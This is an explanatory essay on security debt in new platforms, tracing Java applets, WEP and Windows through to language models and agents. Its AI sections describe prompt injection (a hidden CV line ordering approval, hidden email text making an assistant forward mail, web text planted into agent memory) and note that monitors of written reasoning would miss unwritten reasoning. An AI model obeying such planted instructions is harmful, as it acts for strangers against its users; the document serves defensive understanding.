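# Security debt when a new kind of AI model is deployed

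## What security debt is, and what makes an AI model family new

Security debt is the protective work that a system's makers know or suspect it will need but put off until after release, and the risk that builds up until they do it. The term comes from software engineering and fits new platforms especially well. A platform here means any system that runs other people's programs, handles their data or carries out their tasks, such as a web browser, a phone, a chatbot or a service that lets an AI system act for its user. Java, early wireless networks and, since 2022, chatbots and AI agents all reached large numbers of users while their makers were still learning how attackers would break them. The makers of a new model family, a group of AI models that work in the same way, are in the same position.

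### From technical debt to security debt

The programmer Ward Cunningham came up with the debt comparison while building WyCASH+, a program for managing short-term investments. His team grew the program from a working prototype and rewrote the mature parts many times. In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, Cunningham (1992) compared shipping first-time code to borrowing money. A small loan speeds up development if a rewrite soon pays it back. Until then, programmers pay interest in the time they spend working around code that is not quite right, and enough interest can bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill. Cunningham still thought gradual growth was better in a competitive market than the older practice of working out a program in full before writing any of it, which he likened to paying everything up front.

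Others soon noticed that some of this debt involved security. Jarrett House North's *Technical Debt part II* (2008), a post on a personal blog, called it "security debt" and gave Windows as the prominent example. Microsoft had deferred security decisions and later had to build whole features to make up for weaknesses in earlier ones. The post's other example was a small site for sharing music mixes. Its developer had not guarded against common attacks, criminals filled the site with malware, and the Firefox browser began to block it, which the post described as a kind of bankruptcy. Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the security company Veracode, later developed the comparison into a financial model. His *Application Security Debt and Application Interest Rates* (2011) announced the posts that set it out.

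The debt comparison changes when applied to security because an enemy can trigger a vulnerability deliberately, whereas a bug is triggered by accident. In *Security Debt*, Geer and Wysopal (2013) ask readers to imagine that someone who means them harm has bought up their debt and can demand payment at the worst possible moment. In their view, every software release creates new debt. A company can sometimes clear it by starting again, as Microsoft did when it built version 6.0 of its web server, IIS, from scratch and the number of reported vulnerabilities dropped. If a product has too many installations to replace, its makers can only add protective software on top, which gives attackers more to attack.

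Security debt also differs from ordinary technical debt in the interest it accrues. *Security Debt* (Martinez, Quintano and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 22 publications and concluded that this interest is accumulated risk, whereas the interest on ordinary technical debt is extra maintenance work. The harm comes mainly when someone exploits the flaw, and it never comes if nobody finds the flaw. Because a team may notice no effect for years, rather than extra work every week, security debt is easy to take on to reach the market early.

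### What the yearly figures count, and what they leave out

Veracode publishes the best-known measurements, and it defines security debt narrowly, as any known vulnerability that has stayed open for more than a year. Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) found that 82% of organisations had such debt, up from 74% a year earlier. Among applications at least a year old, 49% had it, up from 42%. Half of all flaws were still open after 243 days, and about 42% lasted long enough to become debt. Flaws in third-party components lasted longer, with half still open after 358 days. The data cover 1.6 million applications that Veracode's own service tested, so they describe organisations that already pay someone to look for flaws. Veracode also sells products for fixing flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the findings.

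This definition works well for comparing one year with the next in established software, but it is nearly useless for a new platform. A product released in January cannot have any year-old flaws by June, however badly its makers built it, and the count will never include a kind of weakness that no scanner looks for. The wider sense, which includes protective work that nobody has started, is therefore the relevant one for the cases that follow, though it is vague. *Vulnerability Patching Across Software Products and Software Components* (2025), a study of products from the software company Red Hat, states that security debt is not a well-defined concept. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and govern information systems, applies the term to outdated systems, deferred repairs and under-resourced security programmes. No one can total up debt in this sense, but it is possible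 to date the events that reveal it.

### The basic terms, in one example

Suppose an online shop has a search box connected to a database that runs commands in a language called SQL. The shop's code pastes whatever a customer types straight into one of those commands. Most customers type something like "blue kettle" and get a list of kettles. But if a customer types a fragment of SQL, the database may run it and return the names and addresses of everyone who ever bought a kettle.

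The careless pasting is the vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not permit. The text that extracts the addresses is an exploit, a working way to use the flaw. The fix is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the customer's words to the database separately, so the database cannot treat the words as a command. If the flaw becomes known or a thief uses it before a fix exists, it is a zero-day. The shop's attack surface is everything an outsider can reach and try to misuse: the search box, the login page, the field for delivery notes, and the borrowed components underneath them.

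SQL injection is an example of security debt. According to David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, the attack was first described in the 1990s but peaked only around 2010, when SQL was a core part of many websites and few had protected themselves. Better habits and safer default settings came only after a decade of breaches.

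### How a language model answers, and why it can mistake data for orders

Most language models in wide use are autoregressive, meaning that they write an answer one piece at a time, from left to right. The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Software first cuts the user's request into tokens. The model, a very large set of numbers fixed during training, then computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the whole computation again on the longer text, until the model produces a token that marks the end. In symbols, the probability of an answer with tokens x₁ to xₙ, given a prompt c, is

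P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

Each factor depends on everything to its left, so the opening words of an answer strongly influence the rest. In the basic procedure, the software never revises those opening words.

Safety training comes after a model has learned to produce fluent text. Developers train it further on examples and ratings that favour refusing harmful requests and following the developer's rules. This adjusts the same numbers that produce every other answer, so that after a request for help with a burglary, the tokens of a refusal become much more probable. Because the training does not add a separate check on every request, one that looks unlike anything in the safety training may still get a harmful answer. Companies therefore often add filters, which are separate programs that inspect what goes into a model and what comes out. A consultant at the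 security firm NCC Group, nccdavid (2024), concluded in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* that builders cannot rely on a model to moderate itself, because its behaviour is probabilistic.

An agent is a model plus a program that turns some of the model's text into actions. The program supplies a list of tools, such as a calendar, a web browser or an email account. When the model generates text that names a tool and its inputs, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model then continues from there. This loop may repeat hundreds of times before the task is done.

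A model receives the developer's rules, the user's request, the web page that the agent has just opened and an email from a stranger as "one undifferentiated sequence of tokens" (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining prompt injection*). If the stranger's email contains a sentence phrased as an order, the model may continue the text as though its user had given that order. This is prompt injection, in which an AI system wrongly treats text placed in the material it processes as an instruction. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system.

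This problem is older than language models. Bruce Schneier's essay *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) describes the American telephone network of the 1960s, where playing a 2,600-hertz tone into a pay phone gave the caller free calls. The network carried its control signals on the same line as voices, so anyone who could imitate the signals could control the switch. AT&T changed the tones, made them more complicated and tried to keep them secret. Each measure stopped some tricks, but others of the same kind still worked. The fix was a redesign, Signaling System 7, which became standard in the 1980s and sent the control signals along a separate channel.

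Parameterised queries gave SQL its equivalent of a separate channel, but language models have none so far. Developers mark which part of the text comes from whom and train models to give priority to the developers' part, and both measures make injection harder. But the marks are only more text for the model to weigh, and David C thinks it quite possible that no one will ever eliminate prompt injection as parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection. Schneier on Security is a little more hopeful and expects that some researcher will eventually find a way to separate the two paths. It explains that this is hard because people want a model to change what it does according to what it is given, as when it summarises a document. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit body that publishes guidance on software security, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem", as *Prompt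 Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported.

### Four ways a model family can be new

Every protection depends on some assumption about the system it protects. A model family is new for security purposes when it breaks one of these assumptions, which tends to happen in four places.

The first is how the model generates its answer. Some filters scan an answer as it appears and cut it off at the first dangerous sentence, which only works if the model writes the beginning before the end. Safety training that mostly teaches a model to open with a refusal depends on the same order, because the opening has to steer the rest. Text diffusion models instead start from a masked answer and fill in many positions over several passes, in any order. Researchers had to find out by experiment whether safety training carries over to them.

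A new model family may also accept new kinds of input. A filter that checks only typed text will miss words that an attacker puts in a photograph. Schneier on Security notes that any system that processes images or video is open to commands embedded in them. The cases that nccdavid collected from older research on image recognition include small alterations to stop signs that led vision systems to take them for speed limits, and written labels that made a system misidentify an object. New inputs can also let more people attack the model. A chatbot that opens web pages is exposed to anybody with a website, as well as to its own user.

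A model family can also be new in how it reasons and what it remembers. Closing a conversation used to remove whatever an attacker had slipped into it, but with lasting memory it may not. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, from August 2026, reported on work by Forcepoint X-Labs, a security company's research group. In that work, hidden text on a web page became a stored "fact" that an agent retrieved and trusted weeks later, during an unrelated task. A test that examines one conversation at a time would miss this. Changes in how a model reasons can also cause existing checks to miss problems. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and some developers monitor those steps for signs of trouble. If a new family did the same work in numbers, without writing it down, such a monitor would have nothing to inspect.

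The last is what the model may act on. Ordinary access control checks whose account a request comes from. An agent works under its user's account, so a request that a stranger planted in an email passes the check as if the user had made it. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, and David C describes language models as inherently confusable deputies. Only the capabilities of the agent's tools limit the harm, so the NCSC article recommends limits that sit outside the model and do not depend on its judgement. In 2024, nccdavid had similarly recommended treating the model itself as a possible attacker and giving it access to nothing that an attacker should not have. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, adds that agents working inside an organisation can become insider threats, while those that deal with public channels are exposed to more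 untrusted text.

Written rules have lagged behind this last change. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* (2026) observed that two widely used frameworks, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the ISO 42001 standard, cover risk committees and documentation but not checking the inputs to an agent's tools, logging injection attempts or testing whether groups of agents stay contained. The benefit of more specific rules is still uncertain. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research lab on trustworthy AI at Stanford, told the publication that no large long-term study has yet compared incident rates under the two approaches.

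One release can change several of these things at once, and the losses then compound. An agent with a browser, a memory and an email account can pick up a hostile instruction on a web page, store it, and act on it three weeks later in a message to someone else. A filter on web pages, a fresh start for each conversation and a check on the sender's account would each have seemed a reasonable protection when designers built it.

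### Three intervals, and an invented case

Comparing a wireless standard from the 1990s with an AI agent from 2026 requires measurements that make sense for both. Three intervals will do for most purposes:

- **Release to first public demonstration**: the time until someone shows openly that an attack works.
- **Release to first known malicious use**: the time until someone is known to have used an attack against people who had not agreed to it.
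- **Discovery to effective fix**: the time from when someone finds a flaw until users have a protection that stops the attack and its obvious variations.

All three intervals are hard to measure exactly. Attackers don't publish what they do, so the first known malicious use may come well after the first actual one. Discoverers often keep quiet while a company works on a repair. If they never reveal when they found the flaw, the publication date has to stand in for the discovery date, which makes the third interval look shorter than it was. Some flaws have no effective fix yet, so their third interval is still running.

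Suppose that a company releases an email assistant that can read, sort and send messages.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The company releases the assistant. |
| 19 March | A researcher finds that hidden text in an email can make the assistant forward other messages, and tells the company. |
| 9 April | The researcher publishes a demonstration, using two mailboxes of her own. |
| 15 April | The company adds a filter that blocks the wording she used. |
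| 22 April | She rewords the hidden text, and the filter misses it. |
| 30 June | A criminal uses the same weakness to obtain a customer's invoices. |
| 14 July | The company changes the design: the assistant cannot write to a new address until the user presses a button that the model does not control. |

The first interval is 39 days and the second is 121. The third runs from 19 March to 14 July, which is 117 days. The April filter does not count as an effective fix because a reworded attack got past it a week later, although the company might prefer to end the interval there and report 27 days. Since the July change, the assistant can't send a customer's mail to a stranger unless the customer approves. The change does not prevent prompt injection, so hidden text can still confuse the assistant.

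On 9 April nobody had lost anything. The researcher owned both mailboxes, chose the wording, and could try as often as she liked until it worked. The criminal had to find people who used the assistant, find wording that still worked after the company's changes, and make money from what came back. Many demonstrated attacks never get that far, so a count that treats each demonstration as an attack on users will overstate the harm. A demonstration still matters to users, because criminals learn where to look at the same time as the company learns of the weakness. The theft came 82 days after the demonstration, and the company took 96 days to change the design.

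## 1995 to 2005: Java, wireless encryption and Windows were secured after release

Java and the first Wi-Fi encryption shipped with defences that their designers had thought about at length, while Windows and Office had much less protection. Outsiders broke all of them, in each case through something the designers had taken for granted.

### Java applets

In 1995 a web page was mostly text and pictures. Java, a programming language from Sun Microsystems, let a page carry an applet, a small program that the visitor's browser downloaded and ran. Anyone browsing the web would be running strangers' programs. In *HotJava(tm)*, a description of its browser, Sun called importing code across a network "an open invitation to security problems" and set out four layers of defence.

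The bottom layer of Java's security was the language, which lacked the operations that let a C++ program access memory it should not. Since a stranger could tamper with the compiler, a verifier checked the compiled code, called bytecode, before the browser ran it. A class loader kept code from each source under separate names and always looked for the browser's own code first, so that no applet's code could be mistaken for the browser's. The top layer limited access to files and network connections, and it relied on the other three.

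Sun released Java with HotJava in mid-1995. By early November, two Princeton students had described attacks on a test version. Mueller (1995) replied for Sun in *Java security* that the next version already stopped all of these attacks. Sun planned to start conservatively and add functions once it could do so securely. In the new version, an applet could not read the user's files and could open network connections only to the computer it came from. Mueller evidently expected developers to complain that the rules were too strict.

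The rule about connections soon failed. On 18 February 1996 Drew Dean of Princeton announced that an applet in Netscape Navigator 2.0 could connect to any computer on the internet. Navigator enforced the rule by looking up network addresses, and an attacker could supply one of the answers. The rule mattered because a company's internal computers often trust one another and rely on a firewall to keep outsiders away, and an applet runs inside the firewall. On 5 March the CERT Coordination Center, which warns the public about security flaws, advised users to install a patch and to switch Java off until they had done so (*Java Implementations Can Allow Connections to an Arbitrary Host*, 1996). Netscape had released a corrected version by 15 March.

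Dean, Felten and Wallach (1996) showed in *Java Security* that Java had more fundamental problems. The Java language forbade certain shortcuts in creating an object, but the verifier accepted bytecode that took them. An applet could therefore create its own class loader, which defeated the checks that every other layer relied on and reopened the hole that Netscape had just closed. Sun's assurance that the browser's own code always came first was false. The security manager, which granted or refused access, was also weak because programmers had to remember to call it before each dangerous operation. Where they forgot, the applet could carry out the operation unchecked. Dean and colleagues concluded that Java in its current form "cannot easily be made secure" and needed significant redesign. They suspected that competing systems would have done no better under the same scrutiny.

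Even so, Java patches came quickly. Gary McGraw and Edward Felten's *A Chronology of Problems*, in *Securing Java*, lists 16 serious flaws from February 1996 to July 1998. Browser makers fixed many of them in their next test versions. Nobody reported a major flaw between August 1996 and February 1997, and some enthusiasts began to claim that Java was completely secure. Then Sun released a new version of its developer's kit, and researchers soon found new holes. McGraw and Felten thought this was natural because each major release added many functions to an already complicated system.

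The redesign came in parts. *Politeness Pays as Secure Java Asks for Privileges* (1996) described a system planned for Navigator 4.0, under which a game could open its own high-score file but not the user's bank statement. New code for granting privileges could have flaws of its own. In April 1997 the Princeton team found that an applet could abuse the code-signing system in Sun's new kit to take the highest privilege anyone had been given. The July 1998 flaw let a malicious class loader replace built-in code, which Sun had said could not happen. As late as October 2000, CERT Coordination Center's *Netscape Java Security Manager fails to prevent URLConnections through netscape.net.URLConnection Class* (2000) warned that an applet without special permission could read files on a Netscape user's disk.

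### WEP, the first Wi-Fi encryption

Wi-Fi sends data by radio, so anyone in range can receive it. The 1997 standard therefore included an encryption scheme called Wired Equivalent Privacy, or WEP. *Intercepting Mobile Communications* (Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner, 2001) lists three goals for WEP: to prevent casual eavesdropping, to keep strangers off the network and to stop anyone from tampering with messages. WEP's designers believed an attacker would have to find the secret key by trying every possibility.

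WEP hides a message by combining it with a keystream, a long run of random-looking bits. A cipher called RC4 generates the keystream from the secret key k, which everyone on a network usually shares, and a number v, which is meant to change with each packet of data and travels in the open. If P is the message with its checksum and C is what goes over the air, then

C = P ⊕ RC4(v, k),

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. When two packets use the same v, their keystreams are identical and cancel out:

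C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂.

An eavesdropper who knows one of the messages can then read the other without learning the key. WEP's designers apparently knew of this danger, since v exists to prevent it, but they gave v only 24 bits, or about 16.8 million values. A busy access point sending 1,500-byte packets at 5 megabits a second uses all of them in about 11 hours. If a device picks values at random, a repeat is likely after only about 5,000 packets. The cards that Borisov and colleagues examined reset v to zero each time someone inserted them into a laptop. A manufacturer could avoid the resets, but the standard did not allow a longer v.

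WEP also failed to protect messages against tampering. It relied on a checksum designed to catch accidental transmission errors. The checksum used no secret key, so an attacker could alter a message and adjust the checksum to match.

Customers had little chance of noticing any of this. The standard set the key at 40 bits because of American export rules, and several manufacturers sold a "128-bit" version with a 104-bit key. The longer key made guessing hopeless, but it made no difference to the new attacks, which did not involve guessing.

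Borisov and colleagues put much of the blame on a lack of outside review. Others had already published the dangers of such checksums, and cryptographers would almost certainly have caught many of the flaws if the committee had asked them before adopting the standard. Even after adoption, researchers had to pay hundreds of dollars to read it.

Once specialists examined WEP, attacks on it followed quickly. *WEP security*, a set of lecture slides, dates the first published weaknesses to March 2000, a harsher analysis by Jesse Walker to October, and the Berkeley group's seven attacks to 30 January 2001. The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal reported the story within a week. Kargl (2001), in *Wireless (In-)Security*, lists further analyses and, in August 2001, two public cracking tools that attackers could use without understanding the cryptography.

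In *Security of the WEP algorithm*, Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner told users not to rely on WEP at all. They advised organisations to treat the wireless network as if it were the open internet and to make laptops connect through a separate encrypted link. Companies with technical staff could do that at once, but most households had to wait for the redesign. It came in two stages, first WPA, which improved on WEP, and then WPA2, which got rid of RC4. By then Wi-Fi had existed for nearly a decade, and some older systems still went on using WEP.

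### Windows and Office

Microsoft had made its products easy to extend. A Word document, for example, could contain macros, small programs that automate tasks. This was fairly safe while people exchanged documents with colleagues they trusted. From 1995, macro viruses used this feature to copy themselves between documents, and email carried infected documents to strangers.

Dan Kusnetzky of the research firm IDC said that Microsoft had dealt with such problems by patching whichever program was at fault "rather than reconsidering the basic architecture" (Swoyer, 2002, *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative*). Larger outbreaks followed, and three of them, "I Love You", Code Red and Nimda, led Bill Gates to act, according to Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* (2012).

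In December 2001 Michael Howard, co-author of a book on writing secure code, spent two hours explaining vulnerabilities to Bill Gates and left him a copy. Gates had read it by the following Monday, according to Howard's account in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022). On 15 January 2002 Gates sent every employee a memo, which The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed in full. He wrote that the company had made its products attractive by adding features and making them "richly extensible", but that none of this would matter unless customers trusted the software. When staff had to choose between adding a feature and fixing a security problem, they were now to choose security. He promised training for all developers, safer default settings and a security review of Windows like the one the Visual Studio .NET team had just completed.

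Observers had reason to be wary. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted this as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, but thought it had a better chance of success because it came from the company's top leadership. Gates's example of good work was a change to the Outlook email program that stopped harmful attachments from launching by themselves. The Register scoffed at this example because Microsoft had taken years to make the change.

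But this time Microsoft was willing to interrupt development for security. USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, citing The New York Times, reported that 7,000 programmers would stop development for February to take security training. In April the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2002) said the initiative might delay the next round of products. The training and reviews grew into the Security Development Lifecycle, a process for security work that runs from design to release, and outsiders could later measure its effect in Windows Vista. Microsoft rebuilt some products, such as its web server, but mostly it changed how it made software and kept the architecture that its customers' programs depended on.

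### How long each one took

| Platform | Release to first public demonstration | Release to first known malicious use | Discovery to effective fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java in Navigator 2.0 | Under 15 weeks | None in McGraw and Felten's list | 26 days to the first repair; by May 1996 for the flaw that undid it |
| WEP | About three years | Not known; public cracking tools after about four years | Several years, until WPA2 and new equipment |
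| Office macros | No clear date; macros are older than the viruses | 1995 at the latest | Over six years to Gates's memo, which only began the work |

Some of these figures make the makers look better than they should. Navigator's 26 days run from Dean's announcement, rather than his discovery, to a patch that the same team soon bypassed. "Under 15 weeks" is an upper limit because Navigator 2.0 was still in testing on 9 November 1995.

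The time between a system's release and the first published flaw depends on how many capable people are looking as well as on how hard the system is to break. Princeton researchers were working on Java within months, and Sun gave them the full source code. WEP went three years without a published flaw, even though its 24-bit limit was in the standard from the start and anyone could buy a copy. Those three years are therefore not evidence that WEP was stronger than Java.

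### Anderson's explanation

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that better technology would not be enough to close these gaps, because bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as weak technology does. His opening example is cash machine fraud. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, banks in the United States had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks therefore had a reason to spend their security money well, and they suffered much less fraud than European banks while spending less.

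Anderson first argues that companies gain by releasing software early. A platform becomes more valuable as more people use it, each extra copy costs almost nothing to make, and customers find it expensive to switch once they have built their work around a product, so such markets tend to have one big winner. He sums up the resulting attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" and calls it perfectly rational. A young platform also has to attract developers, who find strict security a nuisance.

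Buyers do little to correct this, because they cannot tell a secure product from an insecure one. Anderson borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer the average value, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars come to market, and once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, a company that spends an extra year on security may be unable to charge more for its product.

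Finally, the harm often falls on someone else. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's point that a person might happily pay $100 for software that protects his computer but is unlikely to pay even $1 to stop criminals from using that computer to attack Amazon.

Windows fits this pattern well. Anderson notes that Windows 95 and 98 came with little or no security, and that developers could easily bypass the controls in Windows NT. The timing of the change also fits, because security had begun to affect sales by the time Gates wrote his memo. He feared that distrust would keep customers away from .NET, Microsoft's next platform.

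Poor incentives explain only part of Java's security problems. Netscape and Sun were in a hurry, and Mueller's defence of the restrictions suggests that developers were pushing for looser rules. Buyers were also badly placed to judge how secure Java was. Dean and colleagues cite an article in the trade magazine *Datamation* titled "Yes, Java's Secure. Here's Why", dated four days before CERT's warning. But Sun had put real work into security before release and used it to promote Java. Running strangers' code on this scale was new, so much of what went wrong was hard to foresee, and better incentives would not have changed that, though they might have led to more outside testing.

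Buyers' inability to judge security explains WEP's weaknesses best. One manufacturer even advertised 64-bit strength by adding the 24 public bits to a 40-bit secret key. The race to market explains less, because a committee wrote the standard, export law limited the key's length, and the engineers lacked training in cryptography. Much of the harm also fell on the buyers themselves.

Anderson also doubted that certificates would help buyers much. Under its older scheme, the Orange Book, the American government evaluated products that it planned to use itself. Under the later Common Criteria, the vendor chose and paid the evaluator, and so had a reason to look for the most lenient one. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over such evaluations and found none of the results satisfactory.

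Later writing repeats his diagnosis. Schneier on Security's *Security in a World of Physically Capable Computers* (2018) says computers are insecure mainly because buyers won't spend more, give up features or wait longer for secure products. Schneier on Security's *What Will It Take?* (2023) still predicts that nothing will improve until the incentives change.

### When shipping early is reasonable

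These cases don't prove that the companies should have waited, because a delay also deprives users of what they could have done with the product in the meantime. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) presents an economic model of this choice. Unlike a car maker, which has to repair each car, a software company can send the same fix to a million customers for little more than the cost of writing it. It therefore has a reason to release early with more bugs and fix them once the market has grown. Even so, a monopolist in the model releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. When two companies compete, the one whose product offers customers more value releases sooner than a monopolist would, starts with more bugs and spends more on fixing them.

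Software makers also learn what to fix when people use their products. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting on Software*, observe that software producers rely increasingly on customers' error reports to find defects. In his memo, Gates praised the reporting tools in Windows XP and Office XP for helping to find defects in this way.

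In *Providing Security With Insecure Systems*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2010) asks why none of the giant computer disasters that experts had predicted for decades had happened. He answers that ordinary life supplies protections that the technology lacks. Anyone can forge a signature on a fax, but a forged fax seldom does serious harm because people also rely on meetings, phone calls and bank transfers. In an interview with *Communications of the ACM*, he said that organisations behave as though security were important but not urgent, and that accumulated patches generally make systems more reliable.

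Java applets support the case for releasing a technology before it is fully secure. Browser makers could fix most flaws with software changes, researchers usually found the flaws before any known attack, and users benefited from applets in the meantime. If Sun had waited for a formal proof of security, it might never have released Java.

WEP is a poor case for securing products after release, because its repair was not cheap. The flaw was in a standard that every manufacturer had to follow, and the final remedy was a new standard. In the model in *The Effect of Liability and Patch Release on Software Security* (2011), patching makes society better off as long as customers can install patches cheaply or the vendor can develop them cheaply. Users may not install even a free patch. In *Market Segmentation and Software Security* (2018), August, Dao and Kim consider patching less effective than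 hoped, partly because users can choose whether to install updates and have too little incentive to choose well.

Customers' error reports show what breaks in normal use, but an attacker looks for inputs that no normal user would try. Millions of people could have browsed with Java for years without producing the odd bytecode that fooled the verifier. Hostile testing exposed the verifier's faults. In 1997, a group at the University of Washington generated millions of test cases by machine and found 27 errors in commercial verifiers, as Securing Java recounts.

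Fixing flaws one by one can also leave an attacker ahead. Anderson imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. A part-time attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender who tests for ten million hours a year finds about 10,000, or 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance that the attacker's bug is not among them. (Anderson gives 100,000 and 10%, which do not follow from his starting figures and overstate the defender's chances.) The defender can avoid this by removing a whole class of bugs at once, or by making the part that enforces security small enough to check completely. Dean and colleagues had found that Java had no such part, because its security depended on large pieces of code scattered through the system.

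Odlyzko's reassurance depends on people having time to notice a problem and step in. He accepts that computers make actions cheaper, faster and more widespread, and he proposes slowing the risky ones down, for instance by keeping a paper record of electronic votes. If a system acts at once and no one can reverse the result, a patch the following week protects only people who have not yet been harmed.

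## How long new software goes unbroken: measurements from 2010 to 2026

Researchers published flaws in Java within months of its release but took about three years to publish any in WEP. Two cases can't show what usually happens. Studies of thousands of public vulnerability reports found that new software often goes unbroken for its first few months, even though that is when it has the most flaws.

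### The older belief

When thousands of people start using a program, they soon run into the ordinary bugs that are easy to trigger. The maker fixes those, the remaining bugs show up less often, and reports tail off. Fred Brooks plotted this decline as a curve in *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book on managing software projects, from data collected in the 1960s. Companies can use such curves to time a release, shipping once testers find few new bugs each week.

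If vulnerabilities behaved like other bugs, users would be most at risk just after release, and code in use for years would be the safest to build on.

*Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process* (Alhazmi and Malaiya, 2005) had already proposed a different pattern, in which the running total of known flaws traces an S. The total rises slowly while attackers learn the system, then quickly, and finally levels off. The Register (2006) reported on research that fitted such a curve to monthly data. The researchers reasoned that few people use a new product at first and few know much about it. Andy Ozment, a security researcher, objected that Alhazmi and Malaiya's model treated a product's code as fixed, whereas real products change with every version.

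### The honeymoon study

In 2010, Clark, Frei and colleagues tested the older belief in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, using 700 releases of 38 popular products, including Windows, several versions of Unix and Linux, the main browsers, and PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. They compiled over 30,000 vulnerabilities disclosed between January 1999 and January 2008 from public databases and more than 200,000 security bulletins. They counted a vulnerability only if someone had demonstrated a practical exploit for it, and dated it to the day a recognised source first published it.

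The median honeymoon period, from a version's release to its first publicly reported exploitable vulnerability, was 110 days. The shortest was a single day and the longest more than three years. Some of that spread reflects how popular each product was and how many people were studying it, so Clark and colleagues also compared each release with itself:

honeymoon ratio = days from release to first vulnerability ÷ days from first vulnerability to second

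Suppose a browser comes out on 1 January, its first vulnerability becomes public on 1 May, and its second on 20 July. The first wait was 120 days and the second was 80, so the ratio of the first to the second is 1.5. Clark and colleagues call any ratio above 1 a positive honeymoon. It means the first flaw took longer to find than the second, although the product had more flaws to find at the start.

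Of the 700 releases, 431 (62%) had a positive honeymoon. The median ratio was 1.54, or 1.8 without minor updates. If people found flaws at random and at a steady rate, the first wait would be longer than the second in half of all releases, and the median ratio would be 1. If the older belief were right and discovery were fastest at the start, both numbers would be lower still. The results are therefore good evidence against the older belief, but the effect is moderate, since nearly four releases in ten had no honeymoon in this sense. The share with a positive honeymoon also varied by year, from 71% in 2002 to 49% in 2004.

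The method may also exaggerate the effect. Companies often announce several flaws together, and when two appear in the same week, the second wait shrinks to a few days even if nobody has got better at finding flaws. *Milk or Wine*, an earlier study of a single operating system by Ozment and Schechter, dealt with this by counting closely related flaws found within a few days of each other as one. Clark and colleagues do not describe a similar step.

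It is tempting to divide 110 days by 1.54 and conclude that the second flaw typically followed after 71 days. Medians do not work that way, as three invented releases show:

| Release | Wait for first flaw | Wait for second flaw | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 days | 20 days | 2.0 |
| B | 110 days | 220 days | 0.5 |
| C | 300 days | 200 days | 1.5 |
| Median | 110 days | 200 days | 1.5 |

Dividing the median first wait by the median ratio need not give the median second wait, because the three medians can come from different releases. Here the division gives 73 days, but the median second wait is 200. The median first wait belongs to release B, while the other two medians belong to release C. Clark and colleagues make this mistake when they describe the median ratio of 1.54 as if it compared two typical waits.

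Open-source software had a longer median honeymoon than closed-source software, 115 days against 98, even though attackers can read its code and might be expected to break it sooner. The median ratios were 1.23 for open-source and 1.48 for closed-source releases. These seem inconsistent with the overall median of 1.54, since the median of a whole set should fall between the medians of its two parts. The two groups total 679 releases, which leaves out 21, probably too few to explain the gap. The ratios are therefore less trustworthy than the counts of days.

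### Why reused code shortens the honeymoon

A new version of a product consists largely of code from the old one. Clark and colleagues found that 77% of first vulnerabilities also affected at least one earlier version. The share was 83% for open-source products and 59% for closed-source ones. They checked the descriptions of these old flaws and found that 92% were errors in the code rather than configuration mistakes.

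A researcher might report a flaw in version 5 of a media player two months after its release, even though the flaw has been there since version 3. If it had been easy to find, someone would probably have found it while version 3 or 4 was current. So the first flaws found in a new release are mostly not easy ones that testers overlooked. Clark and colleagues argue that attackers' familiarity with the system matters most. People who have spent years with the old code already know much of the new version when it comes out.

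The 77% does not prove this, because most flaws will be old whenever most of the code is old. Better evidence is that the median honeymoon ratio was almost twice as high for first flaws in new code as for first flaws in old code, as one would expect if attackers had to learn the new code from scratch. Another result fits less well. Clark and colleagues had expected first flaws in old code to surface quickly, since attackers had had so long to study it, but 62% of these flaws still came with a positive honeymoon, the same share as in the whole set.

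They left the exact cause open. An attacker who finds one flaw may learn what sort of mistake the programmers tend to make, or may gain tools that speed up the next search. News of the flaw may also attract other attackers. In *Blood in the Water*, Clark, Blaze and Smith (2010) examined whether honeymoons also occur outside software.

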